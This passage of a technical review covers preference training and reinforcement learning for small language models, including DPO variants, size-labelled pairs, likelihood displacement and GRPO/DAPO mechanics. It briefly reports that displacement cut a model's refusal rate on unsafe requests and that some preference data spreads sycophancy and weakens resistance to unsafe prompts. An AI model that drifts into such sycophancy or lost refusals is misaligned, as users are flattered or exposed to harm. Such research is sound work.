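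Other changes to the loss seem to help little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared standard DPO with 19 variants by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, using five random seeds for each method. No variant was significantly better than standard DPO, but the test could only detect large gains. Standard DPO varied by 2.3 points between seeds, and a variant that scored 4.1 points higher still missed the significance threshold. The only significant difference was that SimPO, which normalises by length and has no reference model, scored 11.5 points lower. Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1, whereas the *Tulu 3* tests used 2 and 10, so a poor setting may explain much of the deficit. For a small project, standard or length-normalised DPO with a short search over settings is a reasonable choice.

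### GPT-2 and pairs that need no raters

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compares SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Its two tasks also appear in Stanford's *Default Final Project*, an assignment in which students build GPT-2, so the study probably began as coursework.

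In paraphrase detection, the model predicts whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. A small output layer on top of GPT-2 gives a probability for each label. The preference pairs come from the 283,011 labelled training examples, with the correct label as chosen and the wrong label as rejected. The scores below are for the best epoch on 40,430 development examples.

| Training | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, LoRA (rank 8) |
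|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% | 87.70% |
| DPO only | 89.46% | not run |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% | not run |
| SFT to its best epoch, then DPO | 90.05% | 88.48% |

With full fine-tuning, adding DPO to the best SFT model raised accuracy by 0.18 points, or about 73 more correct answers. Feng and Yang ran each configuration once and chose the DPO learning rate and β on the development examples, so the gain may be noise. Adding labelled examples helped far more, raising accuracy from 83.9% with 28,300 training examples to 88.7% with the full set.

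DPO without SFT did almost as well as SFT, although Raghavendra and colleagues had found it weak on generated text. Feng and Yang attribute this to the similarity of the two training signals. With only two labels, the signals are almost the same. The probabilities add up to one, so the SFT loss can also be written as a loss on the pair:

−log P(correct) = −log σ(log P(correct) − log P(wrong))

The DPO loss printed in the paper is −log σ(β[log P(correct) − log P(wrong)]), which differs from the SFT loss only by the factor β, set to 0.2. This loss has no reference model, and it is unclear whether the runs used one. If they did not, DPO on this task was SFT with a rescaled margin. If they did, the reference model also added a fixed offset to each pair's margin. Either way, the result provides little evidence about how DPO performs on longer responses.

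In the sonnet task, the model reads the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and writes the remaining eleven, after SFT on at most 131 poems. Shakespeare's own lines are the chosen response. To pick the rejected one, Feng and Yang sampled ten continuations per poem from the model and scored them with chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. They kept continuations that scored between 60 and 90, to remove broken text and near-copies, and used the lowest-scoring of these.

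| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Best chrF | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poems as SFT | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| Poems held out from SFT | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| Held-out poems, up to five rejected responses each | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

The SFT model's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 when only the sampling seed changed, so neither gain is distinguishable from noise. DPO on 325 pairs built from the same 65 prompts did not improve on the starting model at any epoch. *Tulu 3* similarly reports no average gain from expanding a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts. Adding new prompts is therefore a better use of a limited budget than building more pairs from existing ones.

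A missing reference model would matter more for sonnets than for labels. The margin would start at the raw difference in log-probability between Shakespeare's lines and the model's own, instead of at zero. The loss would also no longer keep the model close to its starting point.

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.2 points after SFT and by 1.6 after DPO, and LoRA saved no noticeable time. LoRA's memory savings weren't needed either, because full training of GPT-2 takes only about 2 GB before activations and an H100 has 80 GB. The accuracy gap is harder to interpret because LoRA was probably undertrained. In the matched three-epoch comparison, where full fine-tuning reached 89.24% and the best LoRA run 86.34%, the LoRA learning rate was only four times the full fine-tuning rate, whereas Thinking Machines found that a ratio of about ten worked best. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Li found almost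 no gap after SFT (18.4% for full fine-tuning and 18.0% for LoRA). Whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning hardly matters at 124 million parameters, because full fine-tuning fits on almost any GPU.

Li also compared SFT with DPO on longer answers, using pairs that the models generated themselves. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 19.6% to 34.0% with either method, but each result effectively came from a single run because a data loader fault made the seeds identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, with working seeds, SFT reached 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SFT is therefore the better first use of a small budget on tasks with known correct solutions.

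### AI-written labels and a half-billion-parameter model

Open-ended questions have no label to turn into a pair, and human comparisons are expensive. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts, replaces the human raters with GPT-4. Several language models answer each prompt, and GPT-4 rates the answers. The *Tulu 3* team built its own data in much the same way:

1. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, each answer the prompt.
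2. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one.

Labelling the roughly 271,000 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). That is less than four cents per pair, compared with the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human-labelled pair. The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts averaged from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, the worst and best of the five judges tested. UltraFeedback's own labels are free to download, but they reflect GPT-4's preferences, including any for longer responses.

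Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* is an assignment to implement SFT, DPO and a simple reinforcement learning method. One student replaced the assigned reinforcement learning method with GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback with a single GPU. SFT used only the chosen responses, and DPO started from the SFT model with β = 0.1. For GRPO, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored four responses per prompt. The same reward model then compared every trained model with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the official instruction-tuned version.

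| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0% |
| SFT | 43.8% |
| SFT with a length penalty | 54.9% |
| DPO | 59.3% |
| GRPO | 61.1% |

Plain SFT produced long, repetitive text. Asked about buying a house in Lisbon or London, the model greeted the user and then repeated "Confidence: 95%" over and over. The student added a penalty to the SFT loss for responses longer than the example:

penalty = 0.001 × max(0, length of sampled response − length of example)<sup>2</sup>

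A response 100 tokens too long would add 10 to the loss. But the length of a sampled response is a whole number with no gradient with respect to the weights, so adding it to the loss in this form would not change the updates. The 11-point improvement probably has another cause. The early SFT runs also lacked the stricter early stopping that the student introduced later, and training for up to ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 in batches of four could easily have overtrained the model.

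The ranking of the other methods is also uncertain, partly because each result comes from a single run. GRPO was trained on scores from the same judge that evaluated it, which may account for its 1.8-point lead over DPO. The listed evaluation settings allowed SFT responses up to 350 tokens but DPO and GRPO responses only 256, which would cut off some rambling. On 200 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so DPO's 4.4-point lead over the better SFT model would need a considerably larger test to be convincing. GRPO also needed a lot of memory here, as the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter reward model take up 140 GB.

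Endless repetition is a different problem from the length bias that normalisation addresses. The looping model fails to produce the token that ends a response, and its judge marked it down for this, whereas a model with length bias finishes its answers but pads them, which judges may reward. Preference pairs can reduce looping if some of the rejected responses contain loops. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models for reading text from images, keeps degenerate outputs among the rejected responses for this purpose. Padding is harder to notice because it may raise the win rate, but comparing average response lengths before and after training is an easy way to check for it.

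### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the pair worked out above, log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin (0.5) and loss (0.474) as +2 and −3, but the chosen response would be only 37% as probable as before training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall in this way, on test data as well as in training.

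Direct preference optimisation can lower the probability of the chosen answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To see where the lost probability goes, they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on single prompts with one-word answers. When "No" was chosen and "Never" rejected, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" gained much of it. When "Yes" was chosen and "No" rejected, the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.96 to 0.27, but the largest gains went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

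The cause lies in how the model computes token probabilities. Each token z has a vector W<sub>z</sub>, and its score is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction W<sub>No</sub> − W<sub>Never</sub>, so the score of each token changes in proportion to

W<sub>z</sub> · (W<sub>No</sub> − W<sub>Never</sub>)

Two words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and the subtraction cancels what they share. The score of "No" then rises only a little, while the score of any token that better fits the remaining direction rises more. Since probabilities sum to one, these larger increases lower the probability of "No".

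For whole responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the model's internal states at each token. They add up the states for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Displacement also harmed a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% when it was trained to prefer refusals of unsafe requests. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT loss on the chosen response. The score needs only a forward pass through the model, so the filter is practical on a small compute budget. Logging the chosen response's log-probability during training takes even less compute and shows whether displacement is occurring.

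### Pairs written by other models

All the responses in UltraFeedback come from models other than the one being trained. A small model may never write anything like either response in a pair, in which case lowering the probability of the rejected one doesn't correct a mistake the model makes. On-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained, contain its own errors.

In the *Tulu 3* experiments, preference data that included the SFT model's own responses gave better average results than data from other models alone. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found a larger difference. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs made from its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when the pairs came from a 3-billion-parameter model. Both results come from models of 8 billion parameters or more. Smaller models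 may benefit at least as much from pairs made from their own responses, because they have more errors of their own to correct, but this is a guess.

Sampling and labelling new pairs throughout training would give up much of DPO's compute savings. As a compromise, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch from the policy before training and mixing it with existing data. A ready-made ranking model can supply the labels inexpensively. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) samples two answers per UltraFeedback prompt and uses one such model, PairRM, to choose between them.

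If the only preference pairs available contain other models' responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen responses first, which brings the reference model closer to the data. A public checkpoint may also have already gone through DPO. This was true of the instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2, so *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) started from new SFT versions with 135 and 360 million parameters.

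### Pairs of nearly equal quality

When a judge rates two responses almost the same, the label may be little better than random, and the responses may be similar enough to cause displacement. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that the ratings differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs.

Pang and colleagues divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got worse as the gap shrank. Instead of discarding small-gap pairs, as is usual, their method, MixDPO, trains on them differently. It first applies DPO to roughly 90% of the pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then applies SFT to the chosen responses from the rest. SFT avoids displacement because it has no rejected response to push down, and a good response is still a useful example when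 the rejected one is nearly as good.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The test's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| MixDPO, SFT on about a tenth of the pairs | 14.42% | 36.65% |
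| MixDPO, SFT on about a quarter | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, SFT on about half | 3.80% | 2.61% |

The gain depends heavily on how many pairs are moved to SFT. With a quarter of them moved, the length-controlled win rate is already below plain DPO's. The best version's raw win rate is more than twice its length-controlled rate, which suggests that much of its success comes from long answers. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, MixDPO won less often than DPO (16.6% compared with 20.4%). The finding that small gaps weaken DPO is more convincing than MixDPO as a remedy.

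The closest evidence for models under 1 billion parameters comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which tests methods that use the size of the rating gap between two responses as well as which one is rated higher. These methods beat standard DPO on SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the benefit was clearer than at 7 to 8 billion. Each method was compared at the epoch with its highest win rate against the reference model, which probably overstates the gains somewhat. The UltraFeedback dataset already includes ratings, so using them requires no extra labelling. The simplest first step is to drop the pairs with the smallest rating gaps and compare the result with a run on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

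## Preference pairs labelled by model size instead of by a judge

A developer can also label preference pairs by model size instead of paying for a judge such as GPT-4o to rate the answers. Two models from one family, such as the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, both answer every prompt. The larger model's answer becomes the chosen response and the smaller model's becomes the rejected one, without anyone reading either. DPO then runs on the pairs as usual.

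Some labels based on model size are wrong, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues, who set out the method in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, checked their labels by having GPT-4o label the same pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time.

### How two weak answers can improve a stronger model

SFT on a weaker model's answers usually makes a model worse, since it learns to imitate them. The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on such answers can still improve the model, because it learns from the difference (the delta) between the chosen and rejected answers. According to the hypothesis, training on some pairs makes the model's answers better than the chosen one, even when the chosen one is no better than what the model already produces.

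Geng and colleagues tested this by counting bold section headings, which are easy to measure. When prompts asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, because the model began to put nearly every word in bold. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, and using three headings on both sides hardly changed it. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can carry a purely stylistic difference to an absurd extreme.

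The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that a single vector of weights describes. Accuracy depends only on the angle between a model's vector and the correct vector θ\*. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>

where θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub> are the vectors of the stronger and the weaker teacher, scaled to length one. Suppose the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. Their components along θ\* are then cos(0.3π) = 0.59 and cos(0.4π) = 0.31. The difference has a component of +0.28, so it points towards the correct vector even if the student is already right 80% of the time.

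The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which can push the student the wrong way. In high dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student. This figure assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, which may not hold if two real models differ consistently in style.

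### Results on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and kept its 264,806 distinct preference prompts, changing only the answers and labels. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
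| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | many models | 63.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model provides the clearest support for the hypothesis. It scores 11.4 points below the model in training, yet using its answers as the chosen ones still helped. The best pair matched the judged data, and generating its answers took about 6% of the original compute. Labelling the same answers with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, so the judge added nothing here.

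The 0.4-point lead over the judged data is weak evidence of an advantage, because the team tuned the learning rate, β and the dataset size, then kept the best of five random seeds, apparently using the same benchmarks that supply the final scores. The Tülu 3 developers also chose among seeds. About a third of the 6.2-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, but mathematics and instruction-following also improved.

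Across all 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, results improved as the gap between the two generators' average GPT-4o ratings grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training made the model worse when the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Since both generators were much stronger than the trained model, DPO was probably suppressing good answers.

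Model size also doesn't indicate which differences are desirable. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to persuade to give unsafe answers than the 1.5-billion one, and training on its answers lowered average resistance to such attempts from 90.1 to 74.7. Data labelled by a judge lowered it too, but only to 79.1. A tendency to agree with users may spread in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this tendency can pass through neutral data, and its experiments include size-labelled Qwen3 pairs.

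### Size labels beside judged pairs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* uses the method at a larger scale, labelling responses from Qwen3-32B as preferred over those from Qwen3-0.6B. It compares several sources of preference data for the 7-billion-parameter model that answers without long reasoning.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| Judged pairs from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 84.5 |
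| Judged pairs, newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Size-labelled pairs | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Size-labelled and judged pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 |

The newer judge and generators didn't help until the developers deliberately made the rejected answers worse. They suspect that the newer generators were all so good that the two answers in a pair hardly differed in quality. Size-labelled pairs did as well on average as the improved judged pairs but lowered the instruction-following score. The mixture restored it. About two thirds of the mixture's extra 2.8 points come from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the gain is less general than it looks.

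Size labels solved a practical problem for the reasoning model, because few open models produced the long traces needed for a varied pool. SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO that paired them with rejected traces from Qwen3-0.6B raised it to 72.9. Because Qwen3-32B scored 83.2, this result supports size labels but doesn't show that a model can learn from answers weaker than its own.

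*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports another developer's use of the same reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. DPO initially left the model less accurate than its SFT version, but the pairs helped once the team switched off the two mechanisms that balance the load between subnetworks. A conventional model trained with the same recipe had not lost accuracy.

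### A test with small models and five generator pairs

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues reported much worse results for size labels in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts from a judged dataset made for OLMo 2 1B but replaced all the answers with new ones from a single pair of models. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step.

The five generator pairs were Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B. Changes in the table are in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT and seven for the other models.

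| Trained model | Score before DPO | Judged pairs | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 | not reported |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | 45.42 | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 35.98 | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43.93 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

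For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the single-pair results ranged from −0.88 (OLMo 2 7B over 1B) to +0.67 (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B), and no model pair came close to the result from judged data. For two other models, the only size-labelled pairs tested were Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat lost 2.99 points with these pairs but gained 1.14 with judged pairs, while Aya-23-8B gained 0.76 and 1.77 respectively.

Mistral is an exception, because Gemma 2 pairs raised its average by 0.80, slightly more than the judged pairs did. Curci and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between random seeds, so differences of half a point may be noise. The gap of almost five points for OLMo2-1B-SFT is much less likely to be noise.

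### A style feature that predicts the label

The proposed explanation is that DPO learns to recognise which model wrote an answer. A style feature is a property that should not affect the preference, such as bullet points or a particular way of marking the final result. Let p<sub>c</sub> be the share of the larger model's answers with the feature, and p<sub>r</sub> the share for the smaller model. Someone who guesses the chosen answer from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

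accuracy = 1/2 + |p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>r</sub>|/2

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the chosen answer has them, and in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, only the rejected one does. The remaining 38% are ties, and the coin flip is right for half of them. The accuracy is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, which matches the formula.

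More data does not remove this bias, because the 80% and 30% rates are properties of the two generators. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. If the rates are 80% and 30% on mathematics prompts but 30% and 80% on an equal number of chat prompts, both models use the feature in 55% of all answers and the overall accuracy is 50%. Within each kind of prompt, the feature still predicts the label with 75% accuracy, and a language model can learn this because it can distinguish mathematics from chat.

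The formula applies to useful properties too. If the larger model is correct 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, correctness also predicts the label with 75% accuracy. The argument therefore shows that DPO could learn a shortcut, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Curci and colleagues offer three kinds of indirect evidence that it does. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the chosen answer was longer in 81% to 87% of cases, compared with 55% in the judged dataset. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but their chosen and rejected answers differed in formatting. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features separated the answers of one OLMo 2 pair with an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, and those of another pair perfectly. During training, models also learned to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one more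 often with single-pair data than with judged data, a difference of about 27%, without a matching gain on benchmarks.

A large and consistent difference in quality could also explain this last observation, because it too would make pairs easy to rank, and the differences in the two kinds of data may not be equally large. Nobody in the study retrained without the style features, so the causal link remains unproven. The answers were also sampled at a low temperature (0.2), which keeps a model close to its most probable wording and may make its habits more uniform than usual.

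### What more generators can recover

When the generators vary from pair to pair, the feature's accuracy in predicting the label depends on the average of p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>r</sub> instead of a fixed difference. If the difference is +0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.3 in the other half, the average is 0.1 and the feature predicts the label with only 55% accuracy. Some bias remains if a feature correlates with quality in general, for instance if stronger models tend to write longer answers. The generators must also vary within each kind of prompt, or the feature can still predict the label for prompts of that kind.

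For the last column of the table above, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, because parameter count is a poor guide to quality across model families. Each pair contained answers from two different tiers, and the answer from the higher tier was labelled as chosen. An answer from a middle-tier model could therefore be either chosen or rejected, depending on the pair.

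This recovered 34% of the gap between single-pair and judged data for Qwen2-1.5B, 39% for Gemma2-2B and 16% for Qwen1.5-4B, but nothing for Mistral. Most of the recovery was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval, while the average of its six other benchmarks fell by 0.9.

The tiers changed which models generated the answers and how they were ranked, as well as how many there were. A cleaner comparison mixed the models from the five original pairs, with some always supplying chosen answers and the others always supplying rejected ones. This changed the scores by only −0.04 to +0.39 points compared with the average single pair. Variety may help mainly when the same model can supply both chosen and rejected answers, but the differences are too small to be sure.

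Length is easier to control directly. For its chat data, *Olmo 3* kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model was better after reinforcement learning.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict less when finished chat models are considered separately from SFT checkpoints. The large gains in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* came from SFT checkpoints. When the same team trained the finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter version, its average score rose by only 0.4 points. Curci and colleagues also found small gains, mostly on finished chat models, some of which had probably already had preference training.

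The OLMo2-1B-SFT result still conflicts with Geng and colleagues' findings. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT version of OLMo 2, with responses from Qwen 2.5 3B preferred over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Size-labelled pairs raised its benchmark average by 6.1 points and judge-labelled pairs raised it by 7.0. On roughly the same four benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter model's average changed by −0.14 points with size-labelled pairs and +4.80 with judge-labelled pairs. The prompts are unlikely to explain the difference, since both experiments used preference prompts that the OLMo 2 developers had assembled.

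The generators differ more. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs, chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The model being trained learns something useful from such loops. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and they did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair. But the generators cannot be the whole explanation, because preferring Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's raised the Olmo 3 model's score by 5.7 points and OLMo2-1B-SFT's by only 0.67.

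Tuning may explain some of the remaining difference. The learning rates in the two studies overlap, but Curci and colleagues always trained on 128,000 pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues tried four dataset sizes and usually did slightly better with a subset. In *Olmo 3*, scores on two of three benchmarks stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs. The earlier study also chose its settings on the test benchmarks, which probably inflated its results, while the later study chose them on separate data. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a difference of six points.

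An experiment could separate these causes by training both OLMo 2 models on the same prompts, preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over 1.5B's in one condition and Qwen3 32B's over 0.6B's in the other. Each condition would need the same search over dataset sizes, several seeds and a separate validation set. If only the larger model improved, the cause would be the trained model. If the results instead depended on which pair of models wrote the answers, the cause would be the generators. Testing the style explanation requires a further run in which one model rewrites both answers of every pair into the same format without changing their content. If size labels then worked on the 1-billion-parameter model, style differences probably caused the earlier failure.

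Until then, free judged datasets such as UltraFeedback are the safer choice for models of about 1 billion parameters. Size labels are more useful for prompts that no judged dataset covers. Ideally, the pairs would come from several generators and have limited differences in length, and the trained model would be compared with the SFT model at more than one dataset size.

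## Reinforcement learning on mathematics for less than $50

A checker can score each response to a mathematics problem with a known answer, so these problems need neither a judge nor size labels. Two projects have reported complete RLVR runs on such problems for less than $50. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models named Open-RS for about $42. Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71. Open-RS used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and PocketRL used a close variant.

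### One step of GRPO

A reward of 1 for a correct answer means little by itself, because almost any answer to an easy problem earns it. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline, the reward to expect for that prompt. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, avoids the second network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using their average reward as the baseline. The software converts the rewards r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub> of such a group into advantages. The update then makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The advantage of response i is

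A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct responses get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If six responses were correct instead of two, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer result always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the first case. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even in the correct steps of a solution that ends in a wrong answer. If all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the policy.

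Because generation is slow, many runs make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them, and GRPO uses PPO's clipping to limit how far it can move. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

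where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token from a correct response that started at a probability of 0.5 gains nothing by rising above 0.6. A token from a wrong response gains nothing by falling below 0.4. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, in which case ρ is always 1 and clipping never takes effect.

GRPO can also subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model. For each token, the penalty is

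β[π<sub>ref</sub>/π − log(π<sub>ref</sub>/π) − 1]

The bracketed term is zero when the two models agree, 0.19 if the policy has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 if it has halved it. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a program that compares final answers is not limited to such text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

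### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

The original GRPO objective also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that both this division and the division by the standard deviation bias training.

In the group above, each token of a wrong 200-token response has a weight of −0.58/200 = −0.0029, while each token of a wrong 2,000-token response has a weight of −0.00029. Training therefore penalises each token less in long wrong responses, so wrong responses tend to get longer. Among correct responses, dividing by length favours short ones.

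Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one of eight responses is correct and 0.5 when four are, so the same difference in reward counts 1.5 times as much on the harder prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with very large groups in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the chance of a correct answer. The slope of that function is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01, so improvements count most on very hard prompts and, by symmetry, on very easy ones.

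Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") leaves out both divisions. The advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25, and the software divides by a constant instead of the response length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation shrinks advantages almost threefold in a group of eight with one correct or one wrong response. Adam largely cancels the change in overall scale, but the relative weights of prompts and responses still change.

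Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Accuracy on the test problems was similar, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

Both versions have a biased baseline. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response and have no effect. In the remaining groups the average reward is about 0.18 instead of 0.10, so the baseline is too high and correct responses get too small an advantage. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

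*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but makes four other changes:

- **A higher upper clipping limit.** With ε = 0.2, a token at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. This hampers unlikely tokens, and the policy's responses soon become nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8.
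- **Dynamic sampling.** The software discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.
- **Equal weight for every token.** Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group removes the advantage that long wrong responses have over short ones.
- **A length penalty.** In its main run, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

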